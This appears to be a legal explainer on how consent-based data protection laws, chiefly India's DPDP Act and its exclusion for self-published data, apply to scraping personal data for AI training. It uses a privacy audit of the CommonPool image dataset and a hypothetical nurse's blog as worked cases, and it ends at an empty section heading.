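# Consent-based data protection laws outside Europe and the training of large AI models

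## What is a consent-based data protection law, and why does training a model raise questions under one?

Data protection laws govern what companies, public bodies and other organisations may do with information about people. Under a consent-based law, an organisation needs a person's consent to collect or use their information, unless a listed exception applies. India and Canada have laws of this kind. Brazil, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and China also give consent a prominent place but allow more ways to use information without it, so their laws are consent-based in a looser sense.

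Large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from text and pictures that developers copy in bulk from the open web, a practice known as scraping. Web pages contain a lot of information about people, including names, faces, phone numbers, job histories and sometimes medical diagnoses. The developer has never dealt with most of these people and has no practical way to ask for their consent. So whether the training is lawful tends to depend on whether the law allows personal information to be used on grounds other than consent, and on whether it relaxes its rules for information that is already public.

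### The vocabulary

Personal data is information about a person who could be identified from it, even without a name. A job title and the name of a small town may be enough. ANPD's *Brazilian Data Protection Law* (2018), the Brazilian regulator's English text of the country's general data protection law (LGPD), defines it as "information regarding an identified or identifiable natural person". India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the official text of India's Act, defines it about as broadly. The person the data is about is called the data subject, or in India the "data principal".

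Most of these laws also set stricter rules for sensitive data. Brazil's list includes race, religion, political opinion, union membership, health, sex life, genetics and biometrics. India's Act has no such category, so its basic rules are the same for health data as for other personal data.

The controller, which India calls a "data fiduciary", is whoever decides why and how to use the data. Processing is nearly everything one can do with the data. Brazil's definition lists about twenty operations, from collection to erasure. India's covers only digital data and operations that are at least partly automated, but web crawling meets both conditions.

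Finally, a controller needs a legal basis, meaning a ground in the law that permits the processing. Consent is the best known. In India it must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". The request must come with a notice that sets out the data and the purpose, the person must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it, and in a dispute the controller must prove that it gave the notice and that she consented. Brazil's law makes generic authorisations void. Posting something on a public web page doesn't meet these standards, because the author received no notice of the data or purpose and was never asked to agree. A developer who wants to use the page needs another legal basis. The usual candidate is legitimate interests, which permits processing without consent unless the data subject's interests outweigh the controller's.

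### Building a training corpus

A training corpus is the body of text or images that a model learns from. DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that Gadre and colleagues released in April 2023 for academic research, is a good one to follow through, because its makers documented each step. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, retraced the process. With some detail left out, it goes like this:

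1. Crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies web pages in enormous numbers and archives them. CommonPool's makers took its snapshots from 2014 to 2022, pulled out the addresses of images and the text attached to them, dropped repeated links and downloaded the images. That gave them 16.8 billion items.
2. Filter. Software threw out images and captions that it classed as obscene or toxic. A face detector marked where the faces were, so that a script could blur them later.
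3. Remove duplicates. The makers took out items that also appear in the test sets on which researchers grade models. This left 12.8 billion.
4. Train. A developer feeds the items to a model, which adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit them.

Corpora of plain text, the kind that chatbots learn from, go through much the same stages. Wherever an item contains personal data, every stage is processing. Crawling is collection and storage, filtering and comparing are use, and discarding an item is erasure, which both the Indian and the Brazilian definitions name. Training is use again. This is awkward for developers who mean well. A filter that strips out phone numbers has to process the phone numbers first, and by then the crawler has already collected them. Cleaning reduces what reaches the model, but it comes too late to keep the developer clear of the law. (Whether the finished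 model still holds personal data is a harder matter, since models memorise some of what they see.)

Another question is who is legally responsible for the personal data. CommonPool contains links and captions but not the images, so everyone who downloads it runs a script that fetches the images again from the original sites. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times by the time of the study. Hong and colleagues conclude that an organisation that trains on the data normally becomes a controller itself. They were writing about European and American law, but the Indian and Brazilian definitions also depend on who makes the decisions.

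### How much personal data is in there

In July 2026, announcing the English edition of its report on generative AI, ANPD (2026) said that web scraping "may involve the processing of personal data". The word "may" is accurate for a single page but too cautious for billions of pages, as the CommonPool study shows.

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million items, with the default settings. They used character-recognition software to extract the text inside the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags personal information such as names and card numbers, over that text and the captions. They checked the relevant flagged items by eye. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions, but many of its detections were false alarms, including random strings of digits that looked like account numbers, so the manually checked figures are the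 ones worth quoting.

The résumés are the best-documented case. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, 3,634 of which could still be downloaded. After discarding those that were illegible or obviously fake, the researchers had 805. They searched for each person on LinkedIn, on Facebook and in the news, and for 168 of them found at least three matching details, such as middle name, city and graduation year. This implies that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of traceable people, at 95% confidence. Most of the 168 résumés included contact details, and some listed a disability, a religion, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. India and the United States were the most common countries.

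The team also found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. In 142 items, a full name appeared alongside the person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. One photograph showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

To test CommonPool's face blurring, researchers ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 random items and checked the 1,445 in which it detected a face but CommonPool's own detector did not. Of these, 854 did show human faces, which implies 100 million or more images with unblurred faces across the dataset. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, too small for a stranger to recognise easily, but the researchers also found many sharp ones.

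Only about one item in 76,000 in the corpus is a confirmed résumé. But data protection law protects each person separately, and neither the Indian nor the Brazilian definition of personal data sets a minimum quantity. The counts are also lower bounds, because the researchers analysed only English text. The items they studied were captioned pictures, so a corpus of ordinary web prose could well contain more personal data per item.

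### How far the label stretches

India's data protection Act is among the stricter of these laws. Section 4 allows personal data to be processed only with consent or for "certain legitimate uses", which section 7 lists. These include using data that someone voluntarily provides for a stated purpose, providing state benefits, complying with court orders, responding to medical emergencies and disasters, and employment purposes. Model training is not on the list, and the Act has no general ground of "legitimate interests", despite the similar name. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but under a government notification of 13 November 2025, these sections take effect eighteen months later, in May 2027.

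Canada's federal private-sector law, PIPEDA, also requires consent, with exceptions. Its exception for public information covers only the five kinds of source listed in the Government of Canada's *Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information* (2000): phone directories, professional directories, statutory registries, court records, and publications to which the person supplied the information. The government introduced a bill to replace these rules, *C-36*, on 15 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, 2026). The law firm Fasken (2026) expects the bill to broaden the exceptions to consent, for example for training AI models on publicly accessible information. Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill was still pending when Parliament returned in September.

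Brazil's LGPD is one of the looser laws in this group. It lists ten legal bases, with consent first and legitimate interests ninth, and a developer needs to satisfy only one. Calling the law consent-based is a stretch except for sensitive data, where article 11 lists specific consent first and does not include legitimate interests among the alternatives.

The other four fall in between. Singapore's Act permits collection with consent or where another law requires it, but it also has long schedules of exceptions, one of which the law firm Linklaters likens to Europe's legitimate interests ground. China's law lists several grounds, one of which allows processing, within a reasonable scope, of information that the person has disclosed or that someone else has lawfully disclosed. South Korea's law accepts legitimate interests as a ground as well as consent. In Japan, a company can collect most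 ordinary personal data without consent if it makes its purpose known, and it needs consent mainly for sensitive data and for passing data to third parties.

These differences largely determine whether scraping is lawful, because scrapers cannot realistically get consent. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* (the DPDPA is India's Act) that a scraper has no relationship with the people on the pages it copies, and that finding and contacting them is practically impossible.

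### Two ways to favour public data

Lawmakers can loosen the rules for public personal data, meaning personal data that anyone can access, in two ways. A scope exclusion removes the data from the law altogether. India chose this approach, so its Act does not apply to personal data that the data principal has made public or that someone else has published under a legal duty. A consent exception keeps the data under the law but removes the need for consent. Singapore, China, Canada and Brazil chose this approach, and Brazil's LGPD states that waiving consent does not release anyone from the law's other obligations.

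The difference between an exclusion and an exception matters once the data has been scraped. Under an exclusion, the data subject has no right of access or erasure and the developer need not secure her data, at least under that law. Under an exception, these rights and duties can still apply. In Singapore, for instance, a developer who relies on the exception must still pass a test of reasonableness. DSCI, an Indian industry body, noted this in its *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026), which summarises the regulator's draft guidance on generative AI.

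Indian critics object to the exclusion of publicly available data. Law School Policy Review (2026) argues that it stops the Act from applying where AI systems can gather personal data most easily, and NALSAR Tech Law Forum calls the Act a "radical outlier". That description seems fair among national data protection laws, but less so if American state laws are counted. Hong and colleagues describe California and Oregon as also excluding much publicly available information from their privacy laws.

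India's exclusion is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on who published the data, which scraped copies rarely show. Researchers who audited CommonPool found many identity documents on image-hosting sites and often could not tell whether the owner or a thief had uploaded them. They traced one social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, but the copy in the dataset came from a different site. Published data can also disappear from public view. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled links no longer worked, and the server refused access in 19.0% of those failures, but the captions remained in the dataset. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether India's exclusion still applies to data that is no longer public, which the Act does not specify.

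The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, covers public personal data like any other, and a controller must have one of six legal bases, of which consent is only one. Hong and colleagues find it hard to imagine any basis for a corpus like CommonPool except consent, which nobody has obtained, or legitimate interests. The European debate is therefore mostly about how to weigh the developer's interests against those of the millions of people whose data is collected, and regulators have disagreed over whether scraping can pass that test. The GDPR normally prohibits the use of sensitive data, but lifts the ban where the data subjects have plainly made the data public themselves. Controllers must also notify people whose data they obtained from another source, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort.

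### A page to test the laws on

The laws are easier to compare on one concrete case. Imagine a nurse who keeps a blog that anyone can read without logging in. A crawler copies it, and the copy ends up in a training corpus. The page holds four items of personal data:

1. the nurse's own phone number, which she posted so that readers could reach her;
2. a remark that a colleague, whom she names, is seriously ill;
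3. several names that she copied from a leaked patient file;
4. a colleague's entry from the official register of nurses, which the law requires the registrar to publish.

Anyone can read all four, and the crawler collects them in one pass. The phone number is the easy case because its owner posted it. The colleague's illness is health data, which most of these laws class as sensitive, and the colleague had no say in its being posted. The patients had no say either, and the nurse's post came from a leak.

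The third item is plausible. Someone found their leaked medical records in LAION-5B, the dataset that preceded CommonPool, and asked for them to be removed. One of LAION-5B's developers replied that the site hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images".

The register entry is the subtlest of the four cases. The law required the registrar to publish it, but the nurse chose to post the copy on her blog. In India, the question is whether the registrar's legal duty still covers a copy that someone else posted. In Canada, the exception for statutory registries applies only where the use relates directly to the purpose for which the information appears in the registry, and training a chatbot has little to do with checking that a nurse has a licence.

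## Which public personal data does India's Act leave out?

India's Act leaves out public personal data if the data subject published it herself, or if someone else published it because Indian law required them to. The Act covers any other personal data on the open web, however easy it is to find. The phone number on the nurse's page is therefore outside the Act, but her colleague's illness and the patients' names are covered. The register entry is probably outside. A crawler copies all four without identifying who first published them, and most of the argument about this rule concerns that missing information.

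### The wording

Under section 3(c)(ii), as published on India Code, the Act does not apply to personal data if it "is made or caused to be made publicly available". The publisher must be either the data principal herself or someone whom a law in force in India obliges to publish it.

The exclusion applies to each item of personal data rather than to whole pages, websites or datasets, so one blog post can contain some personal data that the Act covers and some that it doesn't. The Act has no separate category for sensitive data, so the exclusion doesn't depend on the kind of data. If a man blogs about his own diabetes, that fact falls outside the Act, just as his job title would.

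The Act's illustration shows that ordinary posting is enough for a person to have "made" her personal data publicly available. In it, a woman blogging her views puts her own personal data on social media, and the Act does not apply to that data. The illustration does not address data about the other people who often appear in blogs, such as friends, employers and family members.

The Act doesn't define "caused to be made", but the phrase presumably covers people who get someone else to publish for them, such as a speaker who sends her biography to a conference website. Two law students writing for the NALSAR Tech Law Forum ask whether a person "causes" publication when a friend tags her in a public photo, or when her name appears in the public minutes of a meeting she attended, and whether she has to intend it. In ordinary speech, attending a meeting doesn't cause its minutes to be published,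 and a court would have little reason to read "cause" that broadly, though a developer could argue for it.

For anyone under 18, the Act's definition of a data principal includes the parents or lawful guardian. On a literal reading, a father who posts his daughter's school report has published it as the data principal, so the Act does not cover the report, even though it otherwise requires a parent's verifiable consent before anyone processes a child's data.

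The legal duty must come from a law in force in India, and that law must require publication, not just permit it. A newspaper that may lawfully print someone's name has no obligation to do so, so its report doesn't take the name out of the Act. An Indian director's address listed in a foreign company register doesn't qualify either, because the listing is made under foreign law.

The exclusion in Section 3 does not depend on the purpose, scale or time of the processing. India Briefing, a business advisory site, points out that the Act has no separate rule for AI training datasets, and that combining or profiling excluded data does not automatically bring it back under the Act. Section 3 takes effect only in May 2027, together with the consent rules it limits.

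### The nurse's page

The phone number the nurse posted is close to the Act's own illustration. As far as this Act goes, a developer can copy it, store it, train on it and ignore a request to delete it. She posted it so that readers could call her, but the test does not depend on her reason.

The Act still covers what the nurse posted on her blog about her colleague's illness, because the colleague did not make it public and no law required the nurse to post it. A developer therefore needs the colleague's consent or one of the Act's "certain legitimate uses" to process it. The same post would be excluded if the colleague had asked the nurse to spread the news, because the colleague would then have caused the publication. The Act also excludes data that an individual processes for a personal or domestic purpose, which may protect the nurse but not a company that copies her blog.

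The patients' names are the clearest case for protection, because no patient published them and nobody had a duty to. That would be true even if the names had circulated on many sites for years.

The registrar's publication of the register entry fits the exclusion, but the crawler took the nurse's copy. If the test is whether someone with a duty to publish the information has made it public, the Act leaves out the entry, even when the crawler takes it from a copy. If the test is whether the particular publication that the crawler copied was made under a duty, the Act covers the entry, because the nurse had no such duty. The wording favours the first reading, because the section refers to personal data and never to the page that carries it. Even on that reading, the exclusion applies only to what the registrar had to publish. If the nurse adds that her colleague has just moved to the night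 shift, the Act covers that detail because it is not on the register.

### Why a scraper can't tell

The exclusion depends on who published the data, for good reason. If it covered everything visible online, a thief could strip a victim of her rights by uploading her file. However, a scraper can hardly ever check who published the data it collects.

A crawl typically records a page's address, its content and the date of the copy. To sort the nurse's page correctly, a developer would need to know that the blog is hers, that the number is hers, that the colleague did not ask her to post about the illness, that the patient list came from a leak, and that the law obliges the registrar to publish the register. The page might show one or two of these. The researchers who traced CommonPool résumés to real people could not have told from a match whether the applicant, a recruiter or a résumé-harvesting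 site had uploaded the file. Software can guess, since a page in the first person under a matching byline is probably the author's own, but guessing across billions of pages would produce many mistakes.

According to the Free Press Journal's *Allow Publicly Available Personal Data For AI Use*, an industry group, the Internet and Mobile Association of India, made the same complaint to the government. It said AI companies cannot practically verify whether users volunteered all the personal data that is publicly accessible, and asked for an amendment. Policy experts quoted in Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal gray zone* (2025) also call the requirement extremely hard to apply to massive, mixed datasets.

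The Act puts the burden of proof on the controller in disputes over consent, but it has no matching rule for section 3(c)(ii). A developer who invokes that section's exclusion would presumably have to support the claim with facts. India Briefing advises companies to record how each piece of information became public, which is sensible for a recruiter with five hundred profiles but nearly useless for a crawl of the web.

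California's privacy law, as the NALSAR writers describe it, exempts information that a business "reasonably believes" the consumer made public. They count those words as a safeguard for consumers, which is fair compared with a blanket exclusion, but the words also protect scrapers. India's section has no similar wording, so a developer who believes in good faith, but wrongly, that a person made their data public is still processing covered data without consent. On this point, India's Act, which critics call too lax, is stricter on scrapers than California's law.

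### Reposts, default settings and deleted posts

Suppose a woman announces her own cancer diagnosis on a public account, a stranger copies it to a forum, and the crawler finds only the forum post. If the exclusion follows the information, the Act doesn't cover the diagnosis anywhere it appears. If it follows each act of publication, the Act covers the forum copy, because the stranger was neither the data subject nor under a duty to publish it. The industry association treats such cases as unsettled, giving the example of information that a person made public to comply with a legal obligation and that others then re-share without her consent. The first reading is better, for the same reason as with the register entry, but the developer would still have trouble proving that the woman published the diagnosis herself, because the forum post looks the same as gossip. The Act should cover a screenshot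 from a locked account on either reading, since she showed the post only to her friends.

Default settings are a harder case. If a platform makes accounts public unless users change a setting, it is unclear whether someone who never opened the settings has "made" her posts public. Section 6 requires "a clear affirmative action" for consent, but section 3 has no such phrase. One reading is that Parliament left it out deliberately, so defaults count. Another is that Parliament, having set such a strict standard for consent, can't have meant people to lose every right under the Act because of a setting they never touched. The first reading fits the text better. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026), in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, prefer the second as policy. They want the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, to issue guidance under which data counts as public if the person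 really chose to publish it, and not just because a default setting left it open or a crawler could reach it.

In July 2026 Meta briefly released Muse Image, a tool that let anyone generate pictures of a person from that person's public Instagram photos. According to Singh's *Consent That Was Never Asked* (2026), Meta included every public account by default, made the opt-out hard to find, and withdrew the feature after three days. If section 3 had been in force, the Act would not have covered a user's own selfies, even if she had opted out of image generation, because the exemption depends on who published the photo. The Act would still have protected friends who appeared in her group shots, unless they had caused the photos to be posted.

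It is unclear whether the exclusion still covers a post after its author deletes it. In May 2027 a developer might still hold a post that a crawler copied in 2020 and the author removed in 2023. The Act will have just come into force, and it counts storage as processing. The exclusion covers data that "is made" publicly available, which could describe the data's present condition. On that reading the exclusion ended with the deletion, and the developer needs a consent it cannot get. But the Act's illustration describes a woman who "has publicly made available" her data, which suggests a completed act that deletion can't undo. This second reading seems likelier, if only because the first would put a developer in breach through the decision of someone it has never dealt with. However, the second reading would permanently leave a post put up for an hour by mistake outside the Act, which Darugar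 and Rajkotwala would like the Board to prevent.

### Rival readings of a mixed dataset

Every large web corpus contains both data the Act covers and data it leaves out. Some lawyers write as though the Act left out the whole corpus. The law firm JSA (2024) describes the Act as allowing "unrestricted use" of publicly available data for training, including scraping. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* says the Act does not cover datasets scraped from public web pages or public social media profiles. Developers like this reading. Meta's public policy director, Sunil Abraham, treated the exclusion as an exemption for scraping and as one reason to train models in India, according to Pandey (2025) in *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data Centres*.

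The Act's exclusion depends on who published the data, but these accounts apply it to any public page. The nurse's page is public, yet the Act still covers at least two of its four items. Shaharbanu and Sharma, lawyers at Spice Route Legal, are warier. In *Publicly available personal data exemption is unclear*, they warn that the exclusion may not give businesses that scrape the relief it appears to.

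Darugar and Rajkotwala set out the narrow reading in the most detail. On their account, when a developer's pipeline mixes excluded and covered data, the Act still applies in full to the covered part, even if the pages were public. They call this "re-entry" and present it as a description and not as settled doctrine. They also apply it to work that begins as research and later feeds decisions about individuals, at which point the Act's separate research exemption stops applying. But they accept that training only on self-published data is wholly outside the Act, and that only Parliament could change that.

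Both camps agree that the Act leaves out the self-published phone number, and no serious reading of the text leaves out the leaked patient names. They disagree about a corpus that mixes the two and can't be sorted. On the text, Darugar and Rajkotwala are right that the exclusion doesn't cover such a corpus as a whole. But a few leaked names don't bring everyone's self-published phone numbers back under the Act, and their argument doesn't require that. In practice, a developer who can't separate the two has to treat everything as covered or accept that some of its processing is unlawful. The industry association's request for an amendment is some evidence that companies see it this way too, since there would be little reason to ask if the broad reading were safe.

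Singh objects that section 3(c)(ii) treats reading a post and assembling a profile as the same act. Even if the corpus is perfectly sorted, a model trained on someone's scattered posts can infer her politics, her health worries or where she lives, though no single post revealed them. Singh is right about training inputs, but there is a fair textual reply for model outputs. A conclusion that a named woman is probably pregnant is itself personal data, and she never published it. The exclusion therefore does not cover that conclusion, even though it covered every post used in training.

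### The minister's answer in Parliament

The government has described the law differently. According to *Scraping public data in India*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, in August 2024 that the Information Technology Act, its rules and the data protection Act cover the scraping of public user data, and that consent is among the requirements. He gave much the same answer on 7 February 2025. According to the official text, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025), organisations that scrape "publicly available user data" must obtain consent for specified purposes before processing it, and the Board can impose penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees).

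This conflicts with the statute. Section 4 contains the duty to obtain consent, but under section 3(c)(ii) the entire Act, including that duty, doesn't apply to personal data that a user has published about herself. The question in February was about social media companies scraping their users' public data, much of which users have posted about themselves, as in the Act's illustration. Prasada was therefore wrong about the central case. He was right about other data, such as posts about other people, leaked files and the account details that a platform holds but doesn't display. His answer would be correct if he meant only those cases, but he didn't say so. The duties he described were also not in force on either date, since the first parts of the Act took effect in November 2025.

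A parliamentary answer cannot amend a statute. Darugar and Rajkotwala say that the August reply "sits uneasily with the plain text" and take it as a sign of uncertainty inside the government. Later statements have not cleared this up. In December 2025 the senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the lower house that the Act covers AI apps and AI models, as The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* reported. His statement is true but does not settle how the Act treats public data, because the Act can cover a model's developer and still exclude some of the model's training data.

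The Home Ministry has taken the opposite position. In a parliamentary committee report tabled in March 2026, it maintained that security agencies never violate privacy when they scrape public posts, because they gather no personal information. The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy* notes that the ministry's own description of scraping includes names and phone numbers, which are personal data on any reading of the Act. The ministry was defending intelligence work and did not interpret section 3(c)(ii), so its view is weak evidence of what the phrase means. Still, a developer who looked to the government for guidance would find that the two ministries disagree.

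Prasada also cited section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers. In the IAPP article, the lawyer Ayush Sahay objects that the section doesn't address the scraping of openly visible sites. Data outside the data protection Act can still be subject to other laws. India Briefing lists website terms, intellectual property, confidentiality and computer-access rules among the things a scraper still has to check.

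### The constitutional objection

In 2017 nine judges of India's Supreme Court held in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* that privacy is a fundamental right. The judgment requires any restriction on privacy to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionality, which includes showing that no less intrusive measure would do. The NALSAR writers argue that section 3(c)(ii) fails two of these three tests. A law that limits a fundamental right must be clear enough to give people fair notice, and they call the phrase "caused to be made publicly available" incurably vague. They cite two cases in which the Court struck down vague provisions, *Balsara* in 1951 and *Shreya Singhal* in 2015. On proportionality, they concede that the state could plausibly aim to promote innovation or cut compliance costs, but reply that Europe and California pursue similar aims with rules that intrude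 less on privacy. According to Singh, the European Data Protection Board has since adopted guidelines, on 7 July 2026, confirming that the GDPR applies in full to scraping for generative AI, with no exception for public content.

The vagueness argument is good, but it applies only to the words "caused to be". A court could cut those words or read them narrowly, and the nurse's phone number would still be outside the Act. The proportionality argument would do more damage to the exemption, but it rests on a more contestable step. Section 3(c)(ii) leaves private companies unregulated rather than ordering anyone to scrape data, so it counts as a restriction by the state only if the state had a duty to regulate them. The NALSAR writers say that *Puttaswamy* imposed such a duty, a positive obligation to enact an effective data protection law. The main question is whether an otherwise functioning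 law breaches that obligation by leaving out one class of data.

Striking down section 3(c)(ii) would also create a problem for journalists, which critics of the exclusion tend to overlook. The Act has no general exemption for journalism, so without the exclusion, a reporter who quotes a politician's public post would be processing personal data under a consent-based law.

Darugar and Rajkotwala draw a more cautious conclusion from the same judgment. They agree that privacy interests survive publication, but argue that proportionality does not permit anyone to disregard a clear statutory exclusion. Courts and regulators must therefore apply section 3(c)(ii) as enacted unless a court strikes it down or reads it down, though they can interpret it narrowly where the words leave room. This seems right, and it means that a developer can rely on the exclusion for data that plainly fits it. *Puttaswamy*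 still applies where the Act does not. The constitutional right binds the state directly, so the security agencies' scraping remains open to challenge even if every post they collect is outside the Act.

### Whether anyone has defined the phrase

The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, which the government issued in November 2025, do not define "made publicly available". Darugar and Rajkotwala report that the Rules also contain no criteria for applying the phrase and do not address platform defaults, scraping, caching or republication.

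A challenge to the Act is before the Supreme Court, but it does not target section 3(c)(ii). According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), the right-to-information activist Venkatesh Nayak and other petitioners are challenging the amendment that lets officials withhold personal information, the exemptions for state agencies, and the provisions on penalties and on the government's power to demand information. In February 2026 the Court refused to suspend the Act and referred the case to a larger bench.

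At a hearing on 12 March, the Court indicated that it would examine what counts as public data and what counts as private, according to Bawa's *Interesting Question Is What's Public Data & Personal Data?* (2026). In late October, it asked the government to respond to a renewed request to suspend the challenged provisions and listed the case for 17 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026).

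The one Indian ruling of 2026 that deals squarely with model training doesn't clarify which public data the Act leaves out. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an injunction against OpenAI, but it decided the matter under copyright law. *Research Rejuvenated*, a Conventus Law article on the judgment, says in a footnote that the public-data exclusion "involves an element of causation". That is the article's interpretation of the Act, and the court did not rule on it.

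The Data Protection Board still has no members, and its power to hear complaints from data subjects begins in May 2027. It could then decide what "made" and "caused" mean in practice, and perhaps tell developers how much checking is enough. Darugar and Rajkotwala point out that the Board can clarify which data counts as public but cannot extend the Act to data that Parliament has excluded.

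## What may a developer do in India with personal data that the exclusion does not cover?

A developer may do little with personal data outside the section 3 exclusion, such as the colleague's illness and the patients' names on the nurse's page, unless the people concerned consent or the training counts as research. From May 2027, the developer will have four possible routes: consent, the Act's list of "certain legitimate uses", an exemption for research and statistics, and the government's power to exempt controllers of its choice.

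### Consent

Consent can work for a company that deals with people directly. A chatbot provider, for example, can show its users a notice before it trains on their conversations. The IT ministry (MeitY) requires in its *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) that the notice make sense without any other document, itemise the personal data, state the specific purpose, and link to a page where the user can withdraw consent, exercise her rights and complain to the Data Protection Board. Under section 5 of the Act, she can choose to read the notice in English or in any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule.

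Consent covers only the data that the stated purpose requires. In one of the Act's illustrations, a telemedicine app gets a user's agreement to read her phone contacts, but the agreement has no effect because the app doesn't need them to provide telemedicine. A user also can't consent for anyone else, so if she asks a chatbot how to help her brother through his divorce, her consent covers her data but not his.

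Getting consent from strangers whose data is scraped is nearly impossible, because the notice must describe the data before the person agrees. A developer can't describe what a blog reveals about the nurse's colleague until it has collected the page, and collecting it already requires a legal basis. The developer would then have to find the colleague, which means gathering more personal data about her. If it could trace the patients in the leaked file, it would have to ask their permission to train on it.

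Under section 5(2) of the Act, a controller that obtained people's consent before the Act took effect can keep processing their data, provided it sends them a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable. This helps platforms with long-standing users, but a developer that crawls the web has no earlier consent to rely on.

In the Act's schedule, as India Code publishes it, the fine for processing an adult's data without the required consent is capped at ₹50 crore (500 million rupees, or a few million US dollars), under a residual heading. The ₹250 crore ceiling that the minister cited applies to security failures. The Board can impose a fine only for a breach it considers significant, and the Act doesn't specify whether a scraped corpus is one breach or millions.

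### The closed list in section 7

Section 7(a) looks the most promising of the "certain legitimate uses". It lets a controller use data that a person has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, as long as she hasn't objected. The Act's illustrations are a pharmacy customer who gives her number to get a receipt and a home-seeker who messages an estate agent. Both give their data to the business that uses it, and the business may use it only for what they wanted. The nurse's colleague gave the developer no data, and even a chatbot's own users enter their details to get an answer, which is a different purpose from training the next model.

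Most of the other uses are for the state, emergencies or employers. Section 7(c) covers a public body's performance of "any function under any law", so an agency with a suitable statutory task might be able to train a model on that basis. An employer might argue that "the purposes of employment" include training an internal tool on staff records, although that would be a generous reading. A private developer with a web corpus could not rely on either argument.

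An earlier version of the law, *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (2019), would have let the regulator approve further "reasonable purposes" for processing personal data without consent, after considering, among other things, whether the controller could reasonably be expected to obtain consent. One example in the Bill was processing publicly available personal data. The 2023 Act has no such clause, and the government can't make rules that are inconsistent with the Act, so Parliament would have to amend it to add a general legitimate-interests basis.

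### Does commercial training count as research?

Under section 17(2)(b), the Act does not apply to processing that is "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes" if nobody uses the data to take a decision specific to a data principal and the processing meets the standards in the Rules. The enacted section requires no government notification, although PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023) described the exemption as one that the government would grant by notification. A developer decides for itself whether it qualifies, and may learn that it was wrong only after a complaint. According to DSCI's *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules*, the rule that implements the exemption takes effect on 13 May 2027.

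The Second Schedule to the Rules sets out the standards. The processing must be lawful, serve the research purpose and use only the data that the purpose needs. The controller must make reasonable efforts to keep the data complete, accurate and consistent, keep it only as long as the purpose requires, secure it, and be accountable for meeting these standards.

Neither the Act nor the Rules define research or limit the exemption to universities, so a company can try to rely on it. Most web corpora would have trouble meeting the necessity standard. Training a model to write may require billions of sentences, but it hardly requires patients' names, so a developer would have to show that it had tried to filter out such data. Accuracy is also a problem because nobody can check every claim about a person in a web crawl, though "reasonable efforts" may not require much at that scale. The limit on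 retention also conflicts with the practice of keeping a corpus to train later models.

The ban on individual decisions matters mostly after release, because training a model involves no decision about the nurse's colleague. But if a recruiter later asks a chatbot about her and it repeats what it memorised about her illness, her data has fed into a decision about her. The developer could reply that the section covers data that "is not to be used" for such decisions, and that this wording refers to the plan at the time of training. That is a fair defence for a general chatbot whose terms forbid such uses, but it would fail for a model built to screen job applicants.

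It is harder to say whether building a product counts as research. A laboratory that trains a model to study memorisation is plainly doing research. If training a model to sell access to it also counted, the consent rule would mean little for any company with a research department. But the section doesn't contain the word "non-commercial", and a court can't easily read it in. A plausible outcome is that experiments qualify and the final training run of a paid product does not, but no Indian authority has ruled on this. Each user of a shared corpus would also have to qualify separately, so CommonPool's academic purpose wouldn't protect a company that downloaded it to build a product.

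### Children's data

Section 9 requires a parent's verifiable consent. It also bans tracking children, targeting advertising at them, and processing that is likely to harm their well-being. Under the Rules, the controller must check that the supposed parent is an identifiable adult, using identity details that it already holds, that the parent volunteers, or that an authorised body vouches for. All four worked examples in the Rules involve a child opening an online account with a parent at hand. A developer that scrapes data usually doesn't know which people are children or who their parents are.

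Whether the Act covers CommonPool's photograph of the unconscious child depends on who posted it. If a parent did, the Act probably doesn't cover it, because a child's parents count as data principals. If a hospital or news site posted it without a legal duty to do so, a developer would need consent from parents it can't identify. The maximum penalty for breaching section 9, on children's data, is ₹200 crore, four times the maximum for processing an adult's data without consent.

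The Rules waive parental consent for clinics, schools, crèches and school transport, and for purposes such as opening an email account or keeping harmful material away from children, but not for model training. The research exemption, however, lifts the whole Act, including the parental consent requirement in section 9. A university could therefore train on children's data without parental consent, and the standards it would have to meet don't mention children.

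In 2026 the government issued a Removal of Difficulties Order, which is meant to fix problems in putting the Act into effect. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), it clarifies the consent rules for children and people with disabilities, and the duty to carry out data audits. The audit duty falls on "significant" controllers, which the government designates by the volume and sensitivity of their data, among other factors, so it could come to apply to large AI developers. The order could not have allowed training that the Act prohibits, because section 43 permits only provisions that are consistent with the Act.

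### Exemption by government notification

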